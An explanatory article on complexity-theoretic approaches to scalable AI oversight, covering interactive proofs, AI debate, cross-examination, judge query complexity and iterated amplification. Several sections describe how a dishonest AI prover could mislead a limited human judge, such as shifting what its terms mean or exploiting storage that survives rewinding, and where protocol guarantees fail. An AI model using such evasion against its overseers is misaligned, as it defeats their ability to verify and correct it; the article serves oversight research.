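# Complexity theory and the oversight of AI by judges of limited ability

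## Checking work that is too large to redo

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not do alone, or not in a reasonable time. People who train a model have to score its outputs, and people who use it have to decide which outputs to accept. Both jobs become harder as the model's work grows longer. One family of proposals comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a checker with limited computing power can verify an enormous computation by questioning the party that carried it out. In the proposals, the checker is a person and the party being questioned is an AI model.

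*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage of a very long document has to be right, and only human judgment can settle what counts as right. An expert could read one whole draft, but training takes a great many, and each would need its own full reading to be scored. In a related example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a model goes through hundreds of pages of company records and outputs a yes or no for each law the company might have broken. The answer is short, but the obvious way to check it is to read all the records.

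### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a host is choosing guests from four people, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee. At least one of Ann, Ben and Cal must come. Ann and Ben may come together only if Dee comes too. Cal will come only if Ann or Dee does. Ann, Cal and Dee cannot all come. There are sixteen possible guest lists, and a host with no better method can try them one by one. To check a given list, such as "Ann and Cal", the host only has to confirm that it meets the four conditions. With a hundred people there are about $10^{30}$ possible lists, but checking one still takes a single pass over the conditions. Logicians call this kind of puzzle a satisfiability problem.

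Complexity theorists call an algorithm quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of length $n$ it takes at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed number $k$. Doubling the length of the input then multiplies that bound by $2^k$. Going through every guest list is far worse, since each additional person doubles the work. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Is there a permissible guest list?" belongs to NP, because the list itself is the proof. Nobody knows a general way to give the host a short written proof that no list works.

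Most researchers believe that some problems in NP lie outside P, meaning that their solutions are easier to check than to find. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the question was still open in early December 2026, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds that the classes differ at 96%. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implied that solving satisfiability puzzles must take exponential time in the worst case. It was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables, and OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. This hardly narrows the practical gap between checking and finding. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still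 amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could hold in memory.

Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "feasible". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. The two classes could also differ even though existing software works well on the cases people care about.

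PSPACE, one of two larger classes that come up throughout the theory of oversight, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives as examples perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the primes below an $n$-bit number. The count goes through some $2^n$ candidates, but the running total fits in about $n$ bits.

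NEXP is larger still. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, a short program could generate a guest-list puzzle with exponentially many guests, and no polynomial-time checker could read through a solution. Theorists have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, but most of the other gaps between these classes are conjectures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. A theorem that extends what a judge can check from NP to PSPACE is therefore useful only if PSPACE is larger than NP.

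### Provers, judges and interactive proofs

In this theory, a powerful but untrusted prover argues for a claim, and a judge with little computing power decides whether to accept it. Computer scientists usually call the judge a verifier. In NP, the conversation is a single message from the prover, such as a guest list, which the judge checks.

An interactive proof lets the judge ask questions and toss coins. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a prover who can see them answers correctly every time. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess how the coin landed, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about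 one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the judge can justifiably be sure that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used the same method to prove that two networks have different shapes, in a 1987 result listed in the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*. The judge picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its labels and asks which one it was.

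Such an exchange is a proof if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover who follows the protocol can get the judge to accept a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a low probability of getting the judge to accept a false claim. Textbooks often set the thresholds at two thirds and one third, but the exact numbers matter little because the judge can repeat the exchange. If a true claim always passes and a false one passes a third of the time, a false claim passes ten independent runs in a row about once in 59,000 attempts.

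Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, as did Babai independently in a slightly different form. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, showed that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time judge, is exactly PSPACE. The paper published in full the last of a run of results from a single month at the end of 1989. For some years before then, there had been reason to suspect that interactive proofs added little to ordinary written proofs. Shamir's result means that a judge who could never play perfect Go, or count the primes below a 300-bit number, can still verify the answer to either problem by questioning a prover who can.

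Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call Shamir's theorem surprising because PSPACE is also the class of questions that a game between two clever players, one arguing each side, can settle. In the theorem, the judge's coin tosses replace the clever opponent. However, the theorem needs a problem with an exact mathematical definition, and it fails when the judge's decisions come from a black box. Much of the later work has therefore returned to two opposing provers.

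### The person as an algorithm

Applying these results to AI requires a mathematical model of the human judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. They gave the AI models unlimited computing power, so that supervision was the only bottleneck. Later work in the field relies on some version of this substitution.

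Given $H$, different ways of training a model correspond to different complexity classes. If people supply the answers and the model imitates them, the model learns to solve the problems $H$ can solve, which are those in P. If people only score the answers that the model finds, the model can solve problems in NP, where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Irving and colleagues matched the first case with supervised learning and the second with reinforcement learning. They proposed debate between two models for answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. They called the complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

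Their theorem also leaves $H$ open to choice. For each problem, some efficient judging rule makes the protocol work, and the person has to follow that rule. In practice, $H$ becomes a set of instructions to a human rater, and the theorem does not establish whether raters can carry them out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the model in one respect. They treated human judgment, which nobody can write out as program code, as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. The judge in their protocols is a simple program that keeps track of the exchange and occasionally consults the oracle by asking a human rater. The provers can consult it too, but in training they do so by using what they have already learned to predict what people would reply. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so the human effort needed for supervision is measured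 by the number of questions the judge asks.

Even when a program checks a proof, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem that everybody had in mind, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. An internal Claude model found the core of the new satisfiability algorithm in 14 million tokens of output with no human input, and the proof checker Lean has certified a formal version. Szeider examined the statement behind OpenAI's version and found that it correctly rendered the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. A contract has no formal statement to compare with, so the oracle has to supply the standard as well as the verdict.

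Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explicitly assumed that the person judging an AI can solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it. A commenter objected that this confuses two kinds of limit, since complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, while people run out of time. People can solve a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, although the general problem is as hard as anything in NP, but they cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. The objection is a good one, because a judging procedure that takes $n^3$ steps runs in polynomial time but would need $10^{15}$ steps on a contract of 100,000 words. The problem remains in more recent work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves its main correspondence for a judge that is an algorithm and leaves an actual human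 to a separate formalization.

### Five questions about a protocol

Researchers describe many oversight protocols as scalable, and the word covers several properties that need not go together. Five questions separate them.

In Shamir's theorem, the judge's work grows polynomially with the length of the question, even when the computation takes exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the number of human judgments stay fixed however long the computation runs. Guan and colleagues tested a protocol with a small image classifier standing in for human judgment, and it reduced the number of judgments far more than the computer time. Their judge consulted the classifier about 76 times, on computations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. Excluding a one-off preparation step, the judge took less time than redoing the computation only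 when the computation needed at least around seven million consultations. At the largest size, it took an eighth of the time.

A protocol can require little computation from the judge but too much from an honest prover. The prover in Shamir's theorem may need exponential time, which an AI model does not have. If defending a true answer takes more computation than the model can do, the true answer loses. Another commenter on Hubinger's post argued that if physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, then no machine can play optimally in a protocol that would solve them, so a safety argument about optimal play does not cover the machines that people can build. "Doubly efficient" protocols address this by requiring that the honest side do little more work than solving the problem would take.

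Protocols also differ in how powerful a cheat they can withstand. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, distinguish protocols that withstand a dishonest prover of unlimited computing power from those that withstand only one limited to polynomial time. The weaker guarantee can greatly reduce the judge's work, but it usually rests on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues question whether relying on these is prudent when AI systems have just refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and, building on that, found a subexponential attack on a problem behind much online encryption. Their own protocol needs no cryptography, but the judge must be able to restore the prover to an earlier state, and the guarantee fails if a dishonest prover has storage that survives the restoring. Debate needs one of the two models to argue for the truth. A protocol "scales" in this sense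 if its guarantee survives as the models become more capable. This sense of scaling matters most for safety, and efficiency figures don't measure it.

The range of problems covered varies just as widely, and a protocol that scales to computations of any length may still not cover a particular task. Chen and colleagues avoid the need for a second prover by considering mainly computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A judge can then check a random sample of the answers, because a false result would require many wrong ones and the sample would probably include at least one. They, too, use the legal contract as an example, but it fits this restriction poorly if a single bad clause makes a contract unacceptable. The verdict can then depend on one answer out of thousands, which a small sample will probably miss.

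The remaining assumption is about the judge, who in the simplest theorems always gives the same answer to the same question and never departs from the rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the more realistic case of a judge whose answers vary at random, and repeated questioning can average out this variation. They require that the models can set out their reasoning in a form that people could have checked with enough time and care. Consistent error is harder to deal with, because human judgment defines the correct answer in the oracle model. A mistake that people make reliably therefore counts as the truth, and an honest prover has to argue for it.

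## Debate between two unlimited provers

The earliest theorems about AI debate limit only the judge and let the models compute without limit. Irving and colleagues set out the game these theorems describe. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A person reads everything and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One model's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each model for winning. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

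The models choose their own positions and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, as lawyers and competitive debaters sometimes must. The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider it an empirical question whether this is true in any particular setting. If it is, they hope that both models will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither model can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

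In one of the paper's examples, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to refute her claim that Alaska was best.

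In a debate about where to travel, nobody lists every advantage of every destination. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of claims, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters pick the strongest reply at every turn. Similarly, a beginner at Go can learn which side a position favours by watching two excellent players finish the game and counting the score.

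### Adding rounds

In a debate, the judge's polynomial-time rule $H$ takes the question $q$ together with whatever the debaters have said. With no debaters, the judge computes $H(q)$ alone and can settle the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement $x$, the answer is yes when

$$\exists x\; H(q,x),$$

that is, when some $x$ makes the judge say yes. These are the problems in NP. In the guest-list puzzle, $x$ is a permissible list.

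Bob becomes useful when Alice claims that no permissible list exists. She has no short proof, but if her claim is false, Bob can refute it by writing down a permissible list. If Bob can search every list and would win by finding a permissible one, but produces nothing, the judge can conclude that there is none. The formula is $\forall y\; H(q,y)$, meaning that the judge says yes whatever statement $y$ Bob makes.

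Some questions need both debaters. Suppose the host asks whether any of the longest permissible lists includes Ann. Alice writes a list with Ann on it, and Bob tries to write a longer one. If Alice offers "Ann and Cal", Bob wins with "Ann, Ben and Dee". But Alice can offer "Ann, Ben and Dee" herself. The only longer list has all four people on it, which breaks the rule that Ann, Cal and Dee cannot all come, so Bob has no reply. Questions of this form have the formula

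$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y).$$

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", in alternation:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1}).$$

For a fixed number $n$ of statements, the problems of this form make up the $n$th level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this correspondence to Stockmeyer and Wrathall, who each published in 1976. Theorists generally believe that every level is larger than the one below, though nobody has proved it. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

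### Why the limit is PSPACE

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer announced the theorem behind this last step in 1976 and gave a full account of it in *Alternation* (1981). They studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At some steps it accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, and at others only if all the branches do. In a debate, Alice picks the branch at the "at least one" steps and Bob at the "all" steps. They proved that this computer can do in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can do with a polynomial amount of memory.

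To see why debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, suppose a computer's complete state, including its memory and its place in the program, fits in 100 bits. The computer has at most $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so if it stops at all, it stops within $2^{100}$ steps. A judge running a billion steps a second would need about forty trillion years to follow that many steps.

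Alice claims that the computer ends by answering yes. She writes down the state it has reached after half of the $2^{100}$ steps. Bob then says whether he disputes the first half of the run or the second. Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, Bob again picks a half, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about two neighbouring states, and the judge runs the computer for one step to see whether the earlier state leads to the later one. Alice has written about 10,000 bits and Bob 100.

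If Alice's original claim is true, she gives the true midpoint every time. Her claim about whichever half Bob picks is then true, and she passes the final check. If the original claim is false, no midpoint makes both halves true, so Bob picks a false half each time and Alice fails the final check. The same argument works for a memory of any number of bits $S$. The number of rounds and the length of each of Alice's messages both grow in proportion to $S$, so the total length of the debate grows as $S^2$.

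Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win. The computer follows one sequence of moves to the end of the debate, applies the judge's rule, then backs up and tries the next move, until it has covered every possibility. It stores only the current sequence and, for each turn in it, whether it has already found a winning move. There are exponentially many debates, but the computer can reuse the same memory for each.

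The halving method works only if every step of the computation has a single correct outcome. Irving and colleagues point out that if a simulation includes random noise, Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Including the random numbers in the question restores the theorem. However, they expect that practical models probably could not learn the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic.

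### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues also use halving to count prime numbers. For example, there are 172 primes below 1,024, with 97 below 512 and 75 above. Suppose Alice says that the total is 173. She must then give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 173. If Alice correctly says 97 for the lower half, she has to say 76 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half, so Alice splits it again, and at least one of her two new counts must be wrong.

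Here is one way the debate could go:

| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 to 1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1,001 | 1 | 0 |
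| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge tests that number, finds that it is $7 \times 11 \times 13$, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, or overstated the count for one half by two and understated the other by one. But if her total is wrong and her counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts is also wrong, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If she had given the correct total, 172, there would have been no error for Bob to follow.

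In this debate the judge does ten additions and one primality test, rather than testing about a thousand numbers. For numbers of up to 300 bits, she would do 300 additions and one test, rather than around $10^{90}$ tests. The method depends on addition, which lets the judge tell at once whether two counts are consistent with a total. Irving and colleagues are less sure about questions that require weighing different kinds of evidence together. A debater could summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues say it isn't clear that this gives the right answer when the parts don't combine by a simple rule.

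### Private questions and cross-examination

In the debates described so far, all messages are public, but complexity theorists have also studied a version in which the judge exchanges private messages with each of two opposing provers. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige and Kilian with determining the power of this version in 1997. One round of private questions and answers lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds let the judge decide exactly the problems in EXP, the class solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the protocol for EXP uses arithmetization, the technique of turning logical formulas into polynomials that also underlies Shamir's theorem. Privacy helps because it prevents each prover from tailoring her answers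 to what the judge has asked the other. Kol and Raz had a commercial use in mind, in which a customer sends the same computation to two competing cloud companies and can find the correct result as long as one of them is reliable.

Cross-examination applies this idea to copies of the same debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define it as a debate in which the judge and both debaters can question separate copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. This is easy to arrange with a language model, because the questioner can run several copies or remove earlier messages from the model's input before asking the next question.

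Researchers at OpenAI proposed cross-examination for debate in 2020, after running debates between people in which the dishonest side kept avoiding refutation by changing what its terms meant. Suppose Alice argues that a contract is safe because the supplier bears all losses and is insured. In fact, a small subsidiary bears the losses and its parent company has the insurance. If Bob disputes the insurance, Alice says "the supplier" means the parent. If he disputes who bears the losses, she says it means the subsidiary. With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice what "the supplier" means before they know which part he will dispute. If they all say "the subsidiary", he disputes the insurance. If their answers differ, he shows the judge the contradiction.

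In theory, this extends debate to problems in NEXP. Consider the guest-list puzzle that a short program generates for exponentially many guests. Alice claims that a permissible list exists, but she could never write it down. In an ordinary debate, Bob might point to the condition that guests 5 and 9 may come together only if guest 12 comes. Alice could reply with choices for those three guests that satisfy the condition, and she could do the same for any other single condition, even if no list satisfies all of them.

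With cross-examination, the judge asks one copy of Alice whether guest 5 is coming, another about guest 9 and a third about guest 12. Each copy receives one name and doesn't know which condition Bob has challenged, so it can't adapt its answer to that condition. If the copies always give the same answer about the same guest, their answers commit Alice to a complete guest list, though she never writes it out. If no permissible list exists, this one breaks at least one condition. Bob names a broken condition, and the judge finds the fault with three questions. If a permissible list exists, the copies answer from it and pass every test. If they answer at random instead, Bob can expose them by having the judge ask the same question several times.

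Bob has to know how the copies will answer, which may involve searching an exponentially long list for the one broken condition. The argument therefore relies on unlimited computing power even more heavily than the PSPACE theorem does. It also gives only a lower bound on what cross-examination can achieve, as do the other results in Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. Some newer protocols have had to do without counterarguments and cross-examination. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists restoring both to prover-estimator debate, a protocol for debaters with limited computing power, as an open problem.

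### How much of the debate the judge must read

Even a debate of polynomial length may be far too long for a judge to read in full. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how few bits she needs to read. They consider a yes-or-no question about an input of $n$ bits. Two debaters who know the input write a transcript, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The judge then reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, and can choose each based on the bits she has already read. The debate query complexity of the question is the smallest number of bits that lets her always decide correctly, provided that the debater arguing for the correct answer plays well.

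Their main technique uses a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose that a circuit with $s$ gates computes the answer, and that Alice is arguing that its output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob has chosen, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits. She then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which makes three more. If the value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if Bob has pointed to the output gate and Alice herself wrote 1 there, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins. The cost is therefore at most

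$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

The smallest useful example is a circuit of two gates that checks whether Ann, Cal and Dee are all on a guest list. The first gate computes "Ann AND Cal", and the second computes the AND of that result and Dee. Suppose all three are on the list but Alice wants the answer to be no, so she must write 0 for the output. If she writes 1 for the first gate, the output gate has two inputs of 1 and should itself be 1, so Bob points to it. If she writes 0 for the first gate, Bob points to that gate, and the judge can see that both Ann and Cal are on the list. In a circuit of any size, a false output means that at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, or about a million, the judge reads at most 23 bits.

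Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another protocol for shallow circuits, in which the debaters walk from the output gate down to a single input bit, taking turns to choose each step. The judge reads the path and the input bit, which together take at most one bit more than the depth of the circuit. For a balanced tree of gates over about a million inputs, which is 20 gates deep, the judge reads 21 bits. For a circuit with as many gates but a depth of 1,000, pointing to one gate requires the judge to read far fewer bits.

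The same technique applies to the judge's own procedure. In any debate of polynomial length where a polynomial-time judge reads the whole transcript, her procedure can be written as a circuit with polynomially many gates, whose inputs are the bits of the question and the transcript. After the original debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate, and Bob points to one. The judge checks only that gate instead of running the whole procedure. If the circuit has $n^c$ gates, she reads about $c\log_2 n + 3$ bits. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the judge reads only $O(\log n)$ bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$.

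Reading only $O(\log n)$ bits also limits which problems the judge can decide. A judge who reads $a\log_2 n$ bits can follow at most $n^a$ different sequences of answers, so there are only polynomially many places she might look. The debaters can leave out the rounds she never looks at, and a table of polynomial size can tell her what to read next. An ordinary debate of polynomial length can then decide the same problem. The table can depend on the input's length but not on the input itself, and "/poly" denotes help of this kind. The full theorem is that $O(\log n)$ bits suffice for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.

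Nobody can do much better than this. If an answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, such as whether the number of 1s is odd, the judge must be able to look at any of them, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ reads. A judge who tosses coins and accepts an error rate of one third saves at most about three reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of one million bits needs only around 20 reads, regardless of how complex the problem is. That figure is closer to the minimum than to the theorem's guarantee, which is about 63 reads if the original judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates and rises with the exponent. Even 63 is very small compared with a million. Proving that some problem in NP needs even $\log_2 n + 6$ reads would also prove that it needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates, and the best lower bound known for any such problem in February 2026 was about $5n$.

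Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved an older and seemingly stronger result in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). They modeled the judge as a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. A voter who picks those bits at random needs only a constant number of them, however long the debate is, and such debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The candidates have to write their statements in a code that makes false claims easy to detect in a small sample. This doesn't conflict with the newer lower bound, because Condon and colleagues don't count the bits the voter reads of the question itself, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit of the input that the judge reads. The newer way of counting is more relevant to an auditor facing hundreds of pages of company records.

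### What the count of bits leaves out

Debate query complexity counts the bits the judge reads, not the length of the debate or the work the debaters do. In the protocol with a million gates, Alice writes a million bits so that the judge can read only 23. The debaters' work is left out because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They leave open whether the judge could still read only a logarithmic number of bits if the debaters' computing power were limited, and whether this happens at all in debates between real language models.

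The number of bits is also a poor measure of a person's effort. A bit giving the output of gate 714,302 is useful only to someone who knows what that gate computes and which two values feed into it. In the theorem, the circuit is fixed in advance and everybody knows it. In a debate about a contract, a single step might be the claim that one clause overrides another, and the judge may need an hour of background reading before she can check it. That step would count as three bits if the contract had a circuit, but nobody can write down a circuit for what lawyers or their clients would accept.

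Irving and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1,729. Because she has said that it is the first, she can't retreat to an earlier one when Bob defends the lemma. The debate narrows to a single inference, which may still contain many terms the judge has never seen. If both debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor and that left adjoints are unique, a judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the object is unique. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a flawed statement that looks logical. They also consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time out of a hundred. The PSPACE theorem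 still holds for her, but they suspect that a real person working this way would make more mistakes.

Irving and colleagues offer their complexity results only as analogies. Their theorem assumes that the judge, who has limited time, never makes an error and that the debaters have no limits. They list a richer theory without these two simplifications among the tasks for future work. The proofs depend mainly on the assumption about the debaters, because the judge relies on Bob to find any mistake and takes his failure to find one as evidence that there isn't one. Hubinger notes that debate reaches a smaller class of problems if one drops the assumption of optimal play and counts only what a polynomial-time judge can verify.

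Counting primes shows how much computation the debaters need. The best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for numbers of up to $n$ bits, or about $10^{45}$ for 300 bits. No machine could run that many steps, so an honest Alice could not state the true total, and if she gave a false one, Bob could not tell which half of the range contained the error. Suppose that in the small example Alice knew the true counts but Bob had to guess which half to dispute. He would reach 1,001 only if he guessed correctly ten times in a row, which would happen in about one in 1,024 debates. In the others, he would end up disputing a number that Alice had described truthfully, and the judge would accept 173.

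## Iterated amplification: answering by splitting questions

In iterated amplification, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in the same year as debate, a person who can't answer a question splits it into easier ones, passes those to copies of an AI model and combines the replies. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper for harder questions. Unlike debate, the method has no opponent to find mistakes.

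*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and evidence about how a design turned out takes ten years to arrive. But a person could ask one copy of the model to compare the costs, another to identify which riders each design would serve poorly, and a third to look for risks. The cost question splits again into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person still decides how much money a shorter wait is worth, and the hope is that the model learns such value judgments from the answers it imitates.

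### The training loop

Let $H$ be the person, $X$ the current model, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ the two working together. A round of training has four steps:

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and asks a subquestion $Q_1$.
2. A copy of $X$ replies with $A_1$. $H$ reads the reply and asks the next subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. $H$ combines the replies into an answer $A$.
4. $X$ learns to produce $A$ when it receives $Q$ alone.

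At the start $X$ answers at random, so it first learns to copy answers that $H$ can give unaided. $H$ can then use $X$ to answer questions that split into those, $X$ learns these answers too, and the process repeats. If $H$ always asks two subquestions and $X$ imitates perfectly, each round adds a level, and after 100 rounds $X$ gives the answers that a tree of about $10^{30}$ people would give. Nobody has to assemble the tree, because $H$ consults only a few copies of $X$ at each round. The finished model answers directly and may use a very different method from the tree's.

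Even so, training would take a great deal of $H$'s time, so a second model, $H'$, learns to imitate $H$'s part of the work and produces the training data for $X$. Christiano and colleagues expect $H'$ to need far fewer examples than learning the whole task would, because it only has to choose subquestions and combine replies. The splits needn't be efficient. If ten copies of $X$ working together do 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from them.

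Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles, with a small network as $X$ and a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, $X$ received a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and had to output where an item would be after up to 63 applications. To find where item 5 would be after twelve applications, the program first queried $X$ for its position after six. If $X$ returned position 40, the program then queried $X$ for where an item at position 40 would be after six more. For a single application, the program could look up the correct answer. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and evaluating a long chain of formulas.

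The network learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, with about twice as much computation per question. But a program did the splitting, and its simplest questions always received true answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

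### A tree of people

Christiano calls the ideal behind the loop HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. Expanding this definition gives a tree of copies of one person, each with limited time and able to consult further copies.

If each person in the tree does polynomial work and the tree has polynomial depth, the split from the 64-item puzzle solves every problem in PSPACE. For example, the person at the top might want to know the state of the 100-bit computer from the debate proof after $2^{100}$ steps. She asks one copy for the state after $2^{99}$ steps, then gives the reply to a second copy and asks what state the computer will reach $2^{99}$ steps later. Each copy splits its question in the same way. After 100 levels, the questions concern single steps,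 which a person can carry out by hand. The tree has $2^{100}$ leaves, but nobody handles more than a few 100-bit states. For a memory of $S$ bits, the depth is $S$.

As with debate, PSPACE is the upper limit, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only one person's notes for each level.

### Variants and their classes

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks amplification and its relatives by the hardest problems they could solve. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a polynomial-time strategy that makes a perfectly trained model answer correctly. The model has unlimited computing power, and consulting it costs the person almost nothing. Readers who checked the proofs found that the person couldn't otherwise stay within polynomial time. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses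 EXP* (2020), moved three of the proposals up a class:

| Proposal | How it works | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies an unaided person | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before a person | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification ("weak HCH") | The model copies a person who can consult it | EXP, at first PSPACE |
| Approval-based amplification | A person who can consult the model scores its answers | EXP, at first PSPACE |
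| Recursive reward modelling | The model maximises a learned imitation of such scores | EXP, at first PSPACE |
| Market making | One model predicts the person's verdict, and another tries to change the prediction | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | A questioner can compare separate copies of a debater | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification ("strong HCH") or market making, with pointers | Messages can refer to texts of any length | R |

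R contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can settle given unlimited time and memory. All the entries are lower bounds.

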